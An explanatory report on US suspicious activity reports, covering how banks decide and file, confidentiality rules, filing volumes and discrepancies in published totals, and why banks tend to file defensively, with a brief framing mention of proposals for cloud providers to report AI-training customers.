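# Suspicious activity reports: filing volumes, defensive filing, law-enforcement use, and the lessons for reports on AI training runs

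## What is a suspicious activity report, and what happens to it?

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report in which a bank or other financial firm tells the government that a transaction may involve crime. Many countries call it a suspicious transaction report. Firms send these reports to a national financial intelligence unit (FIU), which in the United States is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The US duty to report comes from the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970, as amended, which requires firms to keep records and pass information to the government. US firms filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*.

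Researchers have since proposed that cloud companies, which rent out the chips used to train AI models, should report suspicious customers in much the same way. Whether that could work depends a good deal on how suspicious activity reports work now, which is easiest to follow in the rules for banks.

### From an alert to a database

In an invented example, a landscaping company in Ohio has an account that normally takes in about $6,000 a month, nearly all in checks and card payments. In the first half of March, the owner deposits cash on six days at three branches, each time between $8,700 and $9,500, for a total of $55,000. The company then wires $52,000 to a trading firm abroad it has never paid before.

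On 16 March the bank's monitoring software raises an alert. Large banks typically use automated systems for this, according to *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*. That document is part of the manual for US bank examiners published by the FFIEC, the council in which the federal bank regulators agree on common standards. Some systems apply fixed rules to every account, while others adapt and compare a customer's activity with his own past activity and with that of similar customers. Alerts can also come from a teller who finds the deposits odd, or from a grand jury subpoena that prompts the bank to review the account.

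FFIEC notes that lawful events such as a property sale, an inheritance or a gift can make an account look strange. An analyst therefore investigates the alert before treating the activity as suspicious. She opens a case, reads the customer's file and has the branch ask the owner where the cash came from. He says his spring customers pay in cash, but she finds almost no cash in the two previous springs. She also finds nothing that connects a landscaper with the foreign trading firm, so she recommends a report. She can do this without proving that anyone committed a crime, because confirming the underlying offence is the job of investigators.

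The case then goes to a compliance officer, or in some banks a committee, with the authority to decide. The legal test is in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (the eCFR is the government's running online edition of federal regulations). As the text stood in August 2026, a bank must file if a transaction, or several added together, comes to at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of the following:

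- the money comes from illegal activity, or someone is trying to disguise such money;
- someone designed the transaction to evade the requirements of the BSA;
- the transaction has no business or apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for this customer, and the bank has examined the available facts and knows of no reasonable explanation.

The words "has reason to suspect" extend the duty to report to a bank that should have noticed suspicious activity but did not. FinCEN explained in its *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions* (1996) that the phrase was meant to bring an element of due diligence into reporting. The bank regulators add other triggers, including any crime by an insider, whatever the amount.

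The landscaper's deposits look like structuring, which means breaking up cash so that each piece stays under a reporting threshold. That alone may not be enough to require a report. According to NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025), guidance from October 2025 confirms that a bank must report possible structuring only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect an intent to evade. Here the officer also has the three branches, the weak explanation and the wire to go on. She decides to file and writes down why. Recording her reasons would also be wise if she had decided not to file. FFIEC calls the decision "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to look at the bank's process. It also tells them not to criticise a single decision against filing unless the failure is significant or there is evidence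 of bad faith.

The bank must file within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may call for a report. If it has no suspect, it may take up to 30 more days to find one, but it must file within 60 days of detection. According to FFIEC, the period starts when the bank has reviewed the activity and found it suspicious, not when the alert appears. The review need only finish within a "reasonable period of time", so a slower review makes the deadline later. If the analyst reached her view on 24 March, the report is due by 23 April.

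The officer files through FinCEN's electronic system. Much of the form consists of boxes for names, amounts and types of activity, but later readers depend on the narrative, where the bank describes in its own words what happened and why it looks wrong. The bank may attach a small spreadsheet of transactions, but not in place of the narrative. For the landscaper, a useful narrative would give the dates, amounts and branches, the owner's explanation, the lack of cash in earlier years and the name of the foreign firm. If the officer wrote only that the customer had made unusual cash deposits, the report would help almost no one, even if she filed it by the deadline.

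The report then enters a database. Staff at 464 federal, state and local agencies can search it through a web tool called BSA Search, according to FinCEN, and some federal agencies also search the data from their own systems. Police forces without direct access can ask for a search, but GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a study by the audit office of Congress, estimated that relatively few local forces did so in 2018. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) describes how FinCEN staff also analyse the reports and share the results with investigators. They supplied about 540 analyses in fiscal 2025, so the great majority of reports cannot have been analysed individually in this way.

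The bank keeps a copy of the report and the supporting documents for five years. The regulation treats the supporting documents as if the bank had filed them with the SAR, and investigators can get them on request, without a subpoena. A SAR therefore gives investigators access to some of the bank's files as well as a tip. The bank decides what happens to the account. Investigators sometimes want it kept open so that they can watch it, and FFIEC advises banks to get such a request in writing. If the deposits continue, the bank can report them in another SAR, due within 120 days of the last one.

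### Secrecy, and protection for the filer

The bank may not tell the landscaper about the report. The regulation in the eCFR bars banks and their employees from disclosing a SAR or any information that would reveal that one exists. If the landscaper sues the bank and his lawyer subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse and must tell FinCEN about the request. The absence of a report is also confidential, because if banks could freely deny having filed one, a refusal to deny it would amount to an admission.

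FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four bank regulators in September, gives the reasons for keeping reports confidential. Disclosure could warn suspects, discourage banks from filing and endanger the people who file. The statement's main purpose, however, was to explain how much banks may still tell their customers. Banks had asked how they could keep fraud victims and other customers informed without breaking the law. The ban covers the report but not the underlying facts, so a bank may discuss the dates and amounts of transactions, ask where money came from, or tell a customer that it is closing the account over suspected fraud. The regulators accept that a customer who knows the rules may guess that a report was filed, but the customer still cannot read the report and so cannot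 correct mistakes in it.

The customer also cannot successfully sue over the report. Federal law protects a bank and its staff from civil liability to any person for making the report and for not telling the customer about it. The protection extends to voluntary reports, including those on sums below $5,000. FinCEN pointed out in 1996 that the law's wording does not cover criminal prosecution. But when an ordinary bank reports a routine suspicion that turns out to be wrong, it faces little legal risk, while failing to file a report can violate the BSA and lead to a fine.

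### The automatic report for cash

If the landscaper had deposited his $55,000 all at once, the bank would have had to file a currency transaction report (CTR), whether or not it suspected him of anything. eCFR's *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* requires a CTR for each cash transaction of more than $10,000, and eCFR's *Filing of reports* sets the deadline at 15 days after the transaction. One person's cash transactions on the same day count together, which is why the invented deposits fall on six different days.

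Some customers are exempt from CTRs. eCFR's *Reports Required To Be Made By Banks* lists government bodies, other banks, companies on the main stock exchanges and, on certain conditions, established businesses that often handle large amounts of cash. Car dealers, law firms and pawnbrokers cannot qualify as such businesses. Banks must still report suspicious activity by exempt customers. For example, if an exempt shop's cash takings rise sharply from one year to the next, the bank may have to file a SAR.

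A CTR is also easier to check than a SAR. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, an economic model of money laundering enforcement, Takáts (2006) notes that a CTR is easy to police because an examiner can later compare the bank's cash records with its filings. A SAR depends on what the bank knew and how it interpreted the facts at the time, which nobody can fully reconstruct afterwards.

Launderers know the CTR threshold, so they split their deposits to stay under $10,000, a practice Takáts calls smurfing. These deposits trigger no report, though having to split them makes laundering more laborious. The suspicious activity report, which is based on judgement rather than a fixed threshold, was meant to fill that gap.

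### Why 1996, and why "suspicious" stayed vague

Before SARs existed, banks reported suspected crimes on criminal referral forms, sending multiple copies to multiple agencies with the supporting papers attached. Congress gave the Treasury the power to require reports of suspicious transactions in 1992, and in 1994 it told the Treasury to name a single agency to receive them. In February 1996 FinCEN published a rule, effective 1 April that year, that replaced the old arrangement with one form, one place to send it and one database. FinCEN expected banks to file 15,000 reports a year, each taking an hour's work. Many other kinds of firm have since been required to file, which partly explains why the annual total is now in the millions.

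The draft rule drew 30 written comments, and the definition of "suspicious" was the most contested part. Some commenters did not want to report transactions that nobody could definitely link to wrongdoing. FinCEN kept the duty, arguing that money laundering, unlike many crimes, consists of steps that look lawful, such as opening an account or wiring funds, and that a skilful launderer spreads them over several banks so that none sees the whole. If banks reported only what they could tie to a crime, they would miss most money laundering.

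Takáts argues that the authorities left the notion of suspicious activity vague on purpose, so that launderers would have no clear limit to stay within and banks would have to keep learning how laundering is done. The vagueness plausibly has those effects, but the 1996 document only partly supports the claim that the drafters intended them. In it, FinCEN argued that different facts call for different judgements, but it also removed a phrase about departures from "the normal methods of financial commerce" because the phrase gave banks too little guidance. The drafters seem to have accepted vagueness because the rule could not list every trick. Whatever their intent, the bank has to decide what counts as suspicious, and the regulator can second-guess it later.

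### Alarm and record

The report on the landscaper might help investigators in two ways. It could work as an alarm, if an investigator reads it in April, soon after it arrives, and opens a case. It could also work as a record that nobody looks at for a year and a half. Then a federal agent in another state, who is investigating the foreign trading firm for other reasons, types the firm's name into BSA Search. She finds a landscaper in Ohio she had never heard of and a bank that holds the documents.

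If suspicious activity reports are treated as alarms, each weak one takes time that a reader could have spent on a strong one, so a large number of them can do real damage. If they are instead kept as records to be searched, a weak report that matches no search takes almost none of the investigators' time, though the bank has still had to do some work and a customer's affairs have gone into a government database. Someone who expects alarms can therefore see a failure in the same filings that someone who wants records considers a success.

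The system had both purposes from the beginning. The law made the receiving agency responsible for referring reports to investigators, which is how an alarm works, and FinCEN promised in 1996 that the single database would allow both quick distribution and longer analysis. Investigators also describe both uses. In a survey of federal agencies that GAO published in 2020, investigators who used BSA reports said they were most often relevant for identifying new subjects or expanding ongoing investigations. Identifying a new subject doesn't always mean that a report served as an alarm, however, since an investigator can also find new subjects by searching old reports.

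A written SAR is a slow way to raise an alarm. A month or two can pass between suspicion and filing, and the review adds more time. So if a matter needs immediate attention, such as a laundering scheme still in progress, the regulation requires the bank to telephone law enforcement at once and also file the SAR. The call usually goes to the local office of the FBI or of the tax service's criminal investigators.

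### How other countries' units differ

FinCEN, the American financial intelligence unit (FIU), belongs to the Egmont Group, a network of 182 FIUs that do not all handle reports the same way. FinCEN keeps a large database that many agencies can search, so most of the sorting happens after filing, when an investigator has a question.

In the United Kingdom, firms file ordinary SARs too, but a firm that suspects it is about to handle criminal property can ask for consent to proceed. The National Crime Agency, which houses the British unit, then has seven working days to refuse. If it does not answer in that time, the firm may go ahead. If it refuses, the firm must wait up to 31 more days, and a court can extend that period. Someone therefore has to read these reports before the deadline, while the money is still there.

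In the Netherlands, the financial intelligence unit decides which transactions are suspicious, rather than the firms that report them. Firms report "unusual" transactions, some because a fixed indicator such as an amount applies and others because the firm sees possible laundering. The unit compares these reports with police and other data and declares some of them suspicious, and only those go to investigators. Dutch banks therefore have an easier judgement to make than American banks, and a count of Dutch "unusual" transactions doesn't show how many SARs the same banks would have filed under American rules.

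## How many reports are filed, and by whom?

FinCEN received 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), or about 13,150 a day, including weekends. In 1996, it expected 15,000 reports a year, a number that now arrives in little more than a day.

FinCEN counted 62,473 reports in 1996. The new form was in use for only nine months of that year, and the total includes some of the old criminal referral forms. Annual filings passed 200,000 in 2001 and a million in 2006. They fell for the first time in 2009, according to FinCEN's *By the Numbers* (2010). In 2012 the total was 1.58 million, according to Mortgage Daily, a trade news service.

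The largest rise in absolute terms came later, when the number of reports FinCEN received grew from 2.75 million in 2019 to 4.37 million in 2022, an increase of 59%. Growth has been slower since then. The 2019 and 2022 figures come from two consecutive FinCEN notices that estimate how much paperwork SARs cause, both titled *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request; Renewal Without Change* (2020 and 2024).

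| Year | FinCEN's total | Original reports only |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 62,473 | – |
| 2001 | 204,915 | – |
| 2003 | 507,217 | – |
| 2006 | 1,078,894 | – |
| 2012 | 1,582,879 | – |
| 2019 | 2,751,694 | 2.3 million |
| 2022 | 4,367,197 (fiscal year: 4.3 million) | 3.6 million |
| 2023 | 4.6 million (fiscal year) | 3,809,823 |
| 2024 | 4.7 million (fiscal year) | 3,801,691 |
| 2025 | 4.8 million (fiscal year) | 4.1 million |

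### Why the published totals disagree

*Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025*, an article by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, gives a lower figure of 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, up 8% from 2024. Simons (2025), in *SARs Report for 2024*, cites Jim Richards, who once ran financial crimes risk management at Wells Fargo, as explaining that such lower figures cover only original reports. Amended and corrected reports, and those on activity that continues after an earlier SAR, add an estimated 20% to 22%. Compliance Cohort's *CFPB Data Spotlight on SARs on Elder Financial Exploitation* notes that analysis done with SAR Stats, FinCEN's public query tool, also covers only original reports.

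Earlier years fit this explanation. The law firm WBK's note *FinCEN’s Data Shows Continued Increase in SAR Filings* gives just over 2.3 million reports for 2019, and FinCEN's full count is 20% higher. Thomson Reuters (2023) gives 3.6 million for 2022, and the full count is 21% higher. Raising the 4.1 million for calendar 2025 by the same percentages gives 4.9 to 5.0 million, which is plausible given the 4.8 million for the fiscal year that ended three months earlier.

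The two series still show different growth rates, 8% in one and about 2% in the other. They overlap by only nine months, so a surge in late 2025 or a change in the mix of original and repeat reports could explain part of the difference. Small discrepancies mean even less because, according to FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Report Statistics (SAR Stats)* (2020), the same query can return different numbers on different dates and the tool leaves out fields that filers left blank.

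The 5.2 million sometimes quoted for 2018 is a different kind of mistake. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote that financial firms filed 5,241,847 SARs that year. *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2021), a study by the CFPB, the consumer finance regulator, also puts the 2019 total at about 2.3 million. Filings would therefore have roughly halved in 2019, but WBK wrote that the number kept rising each year.

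The 5.2 million figure almost certainly counts activity labels. The SAR form groups its checkboxes into 18 categories of suspicious activity, and a filer can tick several boxes. FinCEN found that 60% of reports in 2019 identified one or two activities and another 38% identified three to five. A little over two million reports could easily contain 5.2 million labels.

The error affects Cato's argument. Cato said that only 1.04 million of the 5.2 million, or a fifth, carried the tags for money laundering, terrorist financing or cyber events. As a share of reports, the figure could be about twice as high, though this would count a report with two of those tags twice.

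### Who files, and about what

The breakdown by type of filer comes from the web version of the annual review, FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025*.

| Type of filer | SARs in fiscal 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Banks, credit unions and other depository institutions | 2.8 million | 58% |
| Money services businesses | 1.26 million | 26% |
| Other | 550,000 | 11% |
| Securities and futures firms | 102,000 | 2% |
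| Casinos and card clubs | 77,000 | 2% |
| Loan or finance companies | 44,000 | 1% |
| Insurance companies | 6,000 | 0.1% |

Money services businesses transmit or exchange money for customers who often have no account with them. "Other" includes bank holding companies, operators of credit card systems and dealers in precious metals. The recent growth has come mainly from banks. Depository institutions filed about 2.5 million reports in fiscal 2023, and money services businesses filed nearly 1.5 million (Brasseur, 2024). Two years later, the banks filed about 300,000 more and the money services businesses about 200,000 fewer.

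The largest category of activity in fiscal 2025 was "other suspicious activity", with 3.2 million reports, followed by money laundering with 2 million, fraud with 1.8 million and structuring with 1.25 million. Cyber events appeared in 74,000. One report can fall into several categories, which is also why people misread the 2018 figure, so the 8.25 million total for the four largest categories counts some reports more than once. FinCEN's figure of 3,250 reports on identification documents looks like a misprint, since its *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024) lists 386,000. That review also lists about 1,500 reports tagged as terrorist financing, out of 4.6 million.

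The finer labels banks choose are often vague. According to Forvis Mazars, the two most common in calendar 2025 were suspicion about the source of funds and transactions with no apparent economic, business or lawful purpose, at about 9% each. Neither label names a crime, as one would expect when banks must report things they can't explain.

A small number of firms file most of the reports. FinCEN found that 12,148 institutions filed at least one SAR in 2019, and that ten of them (six banks and four money services businesses) filed nearly half of the total. Slightly less than 2% of filers filed 81% of the reports, while 56% filed fewer than ten each.

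This has changed only a little. The top ten firms filed about 48% of all SARs in fiscal 2023 and about 45% in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025). That is an average of more than 200,000 reports a year per firm, or nearly 600 a day. The Ohio example, in which an analyst opens a case and calls the branch, is therefore a fair picture of a small bank but probably not of the kind of firm where most reports originate. About 85% of the 2019 reports arrived in batches, which generally means a large filer had automated the filing process.

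### A case in which banks filed 3% of the reports

A count of reports treats every filing equally, although the dollar amounts they cover differ greatly. FinCEN's *Human Smuggling* (2026) examined 67,540 reports filed from 2023 to 2025 in which the filer ticked "human smuggling" or used a key term from a FinCEN alert on the subject. Together, these reports covered about $4.9 billion.

Money services businesses filed 97% of these reports, but their reports covered only $519 million in transactions, with a median of $3,560 per report. Banks and credit unions filed 2,075 reports, or 3%, covering about $3 billion, or 61% of the total, an average of about $1.4 million per report. Another 227 reports, from casinos, securities firms and others, must account for most of the rest.

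Filing is even more concentrated here than in the system as a whole. Three money services businesses filed 86% of their industry's reports, and one of them filed 27,879. Many of the reports used similar language. In 59% of the industry's reports, the filer gave as one reason that it could not verify a family connection between sender and recipient, which must also be true of many lawful transfers. But the evidence was much stronger in the nearly 7% of reports where the customer had admitted that the money was meant to help smuggle a friend or relative into the country.

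The dollar figures don't measure how useful the reports are either. FinCEN cautions that the amounts can include lawful transactions, attempts that never went through, duplicates and typing errors. A $3,000 transfer that gives an investigator a smuggler's name may be more useful than a bank's list of a year's deposits. The totals do show that ranking industries by money instead of by number of reports can reverse their order.

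### Reports that follow almost automatically from a rule

Some reports require little new suspicion. Suppose the Ohio bank keeps the landscaper as a customer and his odd deposits continue for a year. After the first report in April, the bank could file three more by the end of the following April, each covering another 90 days, for a total of four SARs, even if it learned nothing new about him.

According to FinCEN, about 15% of all reports in 2019 were not original ones. Richards more recently estimated that repeat and amended reports make up 17% or 18% of the total, or roughly 800,000 in fiscal 2025. Most of them probably come from banks. Depository institutions filed 2.19 million original reports in calendar 2025 and 2.8 million reports of all kinds in the fiscal year. The difference is about 600,000, compared with about 700,000 for all filers. These figures are rough because the periods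 don't match exactly, but it makes sense that banks would file most of the repeat reports, since they have continuing relationships with their customers, while a money transmitter may see a sender only once.

Repeat reports are sometimes useful, because they can add new counterparties or show an investigator that a scheme is still running. In October 2025 the regulators, including the credit union supervisor NCUA (2025), said that a bank need not do a separate review after each SAR to see whether the activity has continued.

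Reports on cannabis businesses are a purer example. Many states allow the sale of cannabis while federal law prohibits it. A licensed shop's income therefore derives from activity that is illegal under federal law, and its bank has to file SARs, as CRB Monitor News (2024) explained. FinCEN's guidance of 2014 gives banks three labels:

- "marijuana limited", for a business that raises none of the red flags in the guidance;
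- "marijuana priority", for one that may be breaking state law or may touch on a federal enforcement priority;
- "marijuana termination", for a customer the bank is dropping.

The bank files within 30 days of taking on the customer and then every 90 days, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules*.

About 80% of these reports carried the "limited" label, according to FinCEN figures up to December 2024 reported by Marijuana Moment. Banks used this label to report that they had an account for a business that appeared to follow state law. Another 13% were terminations.

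These reports add less to the total than their reputation suggests. FinCEN had received 156,598 of them by the end of September 2020, and CRB Monitor News put the total at more than 389,000 in early 2024. That is roughly 70,000 a year, or less than 2% of all SARs. The number of firms involved is modest too. At the end of 2024, CRB Monitor News (2025) counted 507 banks, 182 credit unions and 127 other institutions as active filers. (The Marijuana Herald gives 816 banks, which is the sum of all three groups.)

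### Comparing countries

The United States, with about 340 million residents, produced roughly 14 SARs per thousand people in fiscal 2025. Counting only original reports gives 12 per thousand, and counting activity labels, as the 2018 figure apparently did, gives at least 24. Because the rate can vary by a factor of two depending on what is counted, a higher rate in one country than in another doesn't by itself show that its banks are more nervous or that it has more crime.

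The differences are larger between countries. The nearest American equivalent to the Dutch count of "unusual" transactions would include both SARs and the 21.5 million CTRs of fiscal 2025, bringing the rate to about 77 per thousand. The smaller Dutch count of suspicious transactions would be a fairer comparison, though not an exact one. British totals include requests for consent as well as ordinary SARs. Canada legalised cannabis nationally, so its banks have no reason to file the routine reports that American banks file on licensed cannabis shops.

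German, Italian and Australian totals need the same checks on whether a report covers a single transaction or a whole case, whether follow-ups count as new reports, and which professions must file. Until someone adjusts for these differences, a ranking of countries by reports per head will mostly reflect their reporting rules.

### Why the number has grown

Defensive filing is the most discussed explanation for the growth, but several other factors would have raised the total without it.

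Congress and the Treasury extended the duty to file to more kinds of firms. Banks and casinos began filing in 1996, certain money services businesses in 2002, parts of the securities industry in 2003 and parts of the insurance industry in 2006, according to FinCEN's *The SAR Activity Review*. The total number of reports rose by 80% between 2002 and 2003. In 2012, filers other than depository institutions filed 46% of all reports. But depository institutions filed 860,858 that year, nearly 14 times the total from all filers in 1996, so extending the duty explains only part of the growth, even in the early years.

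The growth in SAR filings since 2019 has come mostly from firms that were already filing. The number of institutions that filed at least one SAR fell from 12,148 in 2019 to 11,458 in 2022, while the average number of reports per filer rose from about 227 to 381.

Fraud is a likely cause of some of the growth in filings. Reports of check fraud rose from 350,000 in 2021 to 683,000 in 2022, which Simons attributes mainly to crime rings that steal checks from the mail. That increase equals about 30% of the rise in original reports between 2020 and 2022. Reports of elder financial exploitation also rose, from 72,173 in 2021 to 160,394 in 2023. But check fraud then stayed near its 2022 level, and in 2025 it dropped from first to fifth among the labels banks used while total filings rose, so it can't be the main cause of the latest increase.

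Filings also appear to fall when the activity they report falls. Human-smuggling reports dropped by 62% in 2025, from 29,266 to 11,018, and FinCEN notes that illegal crossings of the southwest border in May 2025 were 93% lower than a year earlier. However, filers may also have responded to a change in what the government was asking about.

The CFPB found that money services businesses filed 5,631 reports of elder exploitation in 2015, 29,698 in 2016 and 12,387 in 2020. The exploitation itself seems unlikely to have grown fivefold in a year and then shrunk by more than half. More plausibly, a few large firms changed what they reported or how they labelled it, which is enough to move the national figure in such a concentrated industry.

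Automated monitoring probably has a large effect on the number of reports filed, but the evidence is thin. When FinCEN sampled SARs from two of the largest filers that are not depository institutions, it found that 94% of the longer narratives were long because they listed transactions the filer seemed to have tracked automatically. Only 6% appeared to have needed more analysis. This shows that software helps to write reports at some large firms, but not how many reports began with an automated alert.

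Two other suggested causes are smaller. Simons mentions information sharing between institutions, but according to FinCEN, only about 65,000 SARs in fiscal 2025, or 1.4% of the total, referred to the main legal channel for it. The Cato Institute points to dollar thresholds that haven't been adjusted for inflation, so a reporting requirement that starts at $5,000 covers smaller sums in real terms every year. This must increase the number of reports, but too slowly to explain the 59% jump between 2019 and 2022.

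FinCEN's published totals can be sorted by industry and by activity, but not by how the filer noticed the activity or why it decided to report. For example, the totals don't show whether an extra check-fraud report in 2022 was filed because someone stole another check or because a bank had become more willing to report one.

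## Why do banks report when in doubt?

The position of the person who decides explains much of why banks report when in doubt, although filing totals don't record their reasons. Suppose the Ohio landscaper had made the same six cash deposits but wired nothing abroad, and had shown the branch a folder of handwritten receipts from his spring customers. The compliance officer half believes him. She has to decide whether to file a report without knowing if the money is criminal, and she may never find out.

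| | The money was criminal | The money was lawful |
|---|---|---|
| **She files** | Investigators may use the report, and the bank has met its duty | The bank loses some staff time and faces no penalty |
| **She doesn't file** | The bank risks a fine or a supervisory order, and in serious cases its managers risk penalties too | Usually nothing, unless an examiner later questions the decision |

Filing is the safe choice for a bank whether or not the transaction turns out to be lawful. Takáts wrote in 2006 that the authorities fined banks for failing to file reports but never for reporting lawful transactions, and that nobody questioned a decision to report. Customers can't successfully sue over a report either.

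### What a missed report can cost

Takáts lists early fines of $24 million for Arab Bank, $25 million for Riggs Bank and $50 million for AmSouth Bank. Fines have since grown. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN issued three civil penalties totaling more than $1.3 billion, including one against TD Bank in October 2024.

Regulators can also order a bank to repair its controls and specify how. In some circumstances the law requires them to issue a cease-and-desist order, according to DLA Piper's *Federal agencies provide guidance on Bank Secrecy Act and anti-money laundering enforcement* (2020). An order may include a "look-back", in which the bank reviews months or years of old transactions and files late reports on what it missed. The reviewers know that the regulator already thinks the bank reported too little, so they have good reason to file on anything doubtful.

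Individuals can also be liable. FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the former chief operational risk officer of U.S. Bank, $450,000 for failing to prevent the bank's violations. He was a senior executive and was not fined for misjudging a single case, but the fine might still worry compliance officers. In the mid-2000s banks also feared prosecution. *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, an article from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes complaints from bankers and regulators that the government was "criminalizing" compliance. The Justice Department responded by requiring its headquarters to approve such prosecutions.

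### What one report costs the bank

The official estimate is 1.98 hours per report. It comes from FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), which divides the work into six stages:

1. running a monitoring system;
2. reviewing its alerts;
3. building the serious alerts into cases;
4. reviewing each case and deciding whether to file;
5. writing up the decision, if the bank does not file;
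6. preparing, filing and storing the report, if it does.

FinCEN left out the first three stages because it lacked the data to estimate their burden. For the remaining stages, it allowed 20 minutes to review a new case and 25 minutes to document a decision not to file. It assumed that 42% of cases end in a report, based on a survey of 13 banks. The 1.98 hours therefore include time spent on cases that produced no report. Those cases took about 44% of the total hours, by FinCEN's figures.

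FinCEN's *Supporting Statement* for the 2024 renewal applied the same estimate to the 4.37 million reports filed in 2022, which gave a total of 8.6 million hours and $327 million a year, or about $75 per report.

The banks' own figure is nearly eleven times as high. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), which represents large US banks, surveyed 15 members with at least $100 billion in assets each. It divided the yearly hours of everyone who worked on alerts, investigations, drafting and quality checks by the number of reports filed. The result was 21.41 hours per report, which would cost about $800 at FinCEN's wage rate.

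FinCEN declined to use this figure because the survey covered only very large banks and gave no breakdown by task. Three commenters accepted FinCEN's own estimate of 1.98 hours, and five, including the Bank Policy Institute, disputed it. Five trade groups objected again in the institute's *Request for Comments Regarding Reports by Financial Institutions of Suspicious Transactions* (2024). They pointed out that a bank must review alerts and build cases before it can file a report, and that FinCEN had not reassessed its estimate since 2020.

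The trade groups are right that 1.98 hours leaves out necessary work, as FinCEN acknowledges. The higher figure is probably closer to what a very large bank spends in total, though banks that want lighter rules have an interest in a high number. Nobody has shown that that figure holds for a small bank or a money transmitter.

The officer faces neither average, however. By the time the landscaper's file reaches her, the bank has already paid for the alert and the investigation, and her choice affects only the last step. FinCEN's totals for 2019 imply that filing a report took 49 minutes and $27 of labour on average, while writing up a decision not to file took 25 minutes and $12. Filing therefore cost about $15 more, so it is the cheaper choice if she thinks there is more than a one in 65,000 chance that not filing will cost the bank a million dollars. The averages include quick repeat reports,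 so a new report from a bank must cost more than this. But even if the difference were ten times as large, filing would be cheaper whenever that chance was above one in 6,500.

Compliance is still expensive. GAO estimated that complying with the BSA cost 11 banks between $14,000 and $21 million each in 2018. At the three smallest banks, this was about 2% of operating expenses. Reporting requirements made up 28% of compliance costs on average. To save money, a bank would have to generate fewer alerts or investigate them less, and supervisors watch those steps most closely.

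### Examiners and the paper trail

An examiner may read the officer's decision a year later, perhaps knowing what the landscaper did next. FFIEC tells examiners to sample a bank's decisions and check that each is "supported and reasonable", whether the bank filed or not. Examiners also search customer accounts for activity the bank should have reported but didn't, but the procedures include no equivalent search for unnecessary reports. When examiners sample the filed reports, they check that the facts are accurate and the narrative is clear.

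WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, describes enforcement attorneys who second-guessed decisions not to file if the bank had not justified them exhaustively. The Treasury now makes a similar complaint about supervision. Hurley (2025), in *Remarks by Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence John K. Hurley*, said that regulatory pressure had led to more and more reports of little use, and that examiners had their own incentives to protect themselves with paperwork. Both were arguing for lighter rules, but the complaint is an old one. In CU Times' *Credit Unions Increase SAR Filings by Leaps and Bounds* (2006), a lawyer for a credit union association linked the rise in filings to closer scrutiny by examiners and said that some of it was probably defensive. (A colleague at another association gave part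 of the credit to better software.)

Within a bank, the manager who knows the customer is the person most likely to argue against a report, but he isn't allowed to overrule the compliance officer. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2021), the American Bankers Association's magazine, regulators have fined and sanctioned banks where the business side overruled compliance. The rule makes sense because a manager who earns money from a customer may not want to see a problem, but it also means that a manager's honest knowledge of the customer carries less weight in a doubtful case.

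If the officer decides not to file, she has to think about how to justify that decision later. Under the FFIEC's manual, banks should document such decisions and give the specific reason. On FinCEN's assumptions, firms documented 3.2 million decisions not to file in 2019, which took 1.3 million hours.

FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, issued jointly with the bank regulators in October 2025, states that there is no "requirement or expectation" that a bank document a decision not to file, and that a short statement is usually enough if the bank chooses to document one. Wipfli's *New SAR guidance*, from an accounting and consulting firm, found the word "expectation" hard to reconcile with the past, because numerous public enforcement actions had specifically required the penalised institution to improve its records of these decisions.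 FFIEC now refers examiners to the new answers, but the law firm K&L Gates still considers it prudent to keep the records, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. That seems sensible for the bank, because without a note from the time, the officer would have little to show an examiner who thinks the landscaper's receipts were obviously fake.

### Alert limits and the low bar of suspicion

Monitoring software raises an alert when transactions exceed set limits. If a bank sets the limits high, its staff have fewer alerts to clear but miss more suspicious activity. FFIEC says the limits should be reasonable and suited to the bank's risks, and that a bank should not set the volume of alerts solely to fit its staffing.

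FinCEN (2018) found that U.S. Bank had capped the number of alerts its monitoring system could generate and put too few resources into its anti-money-laundering programme. Steptoe's *FinCEN Penalizes Compliance Officer for Anti-Money Laundering Failures* explains that from 2007 to April 2012 the bank's staff ran "below-threshold testing", investigating activity just under the alert limits to see what was being missed. They found a significant amount of suspicious activity there. FinCEN used those findings against the bank and announced a penalty of $185 million.

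The case against U.S. Bank was strong, but other banks could reasonably conclude from it that they should set low limits for triggering a review. A low limit doesn't oblige anyone to file, but it sends the officer more weak cases, and each one the officer doesn't file on leaves a record that the bank saw the activity and didn't report it. Better software can create a similar risk because it may reveal what the old system missed. Hurley said that a team that uses better software to cut its false alarms should be "celebrated, not written up".

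The legal test adds to the pressure because doubt can itself create a duty to report. The landscaper's deposits are out of character, so the officer must report them unless she finds his receipts a reasonable explanation, and half believing him may not be enough.

In The CFO's *FinCEN files*, Andrew Northage of the law firm Walker Morris describes a similar problem in Britain, where he calls the threshold for suspicion "as low a bar as you can get". He says a firm asks whether it would be completely absurd to suspect money laundering, and if not, it reports to keep itself out of trouble. This is a practitioner's complaint about British rules, and American law at least lets a bank decide not to report if it finds a reasonable explanation.

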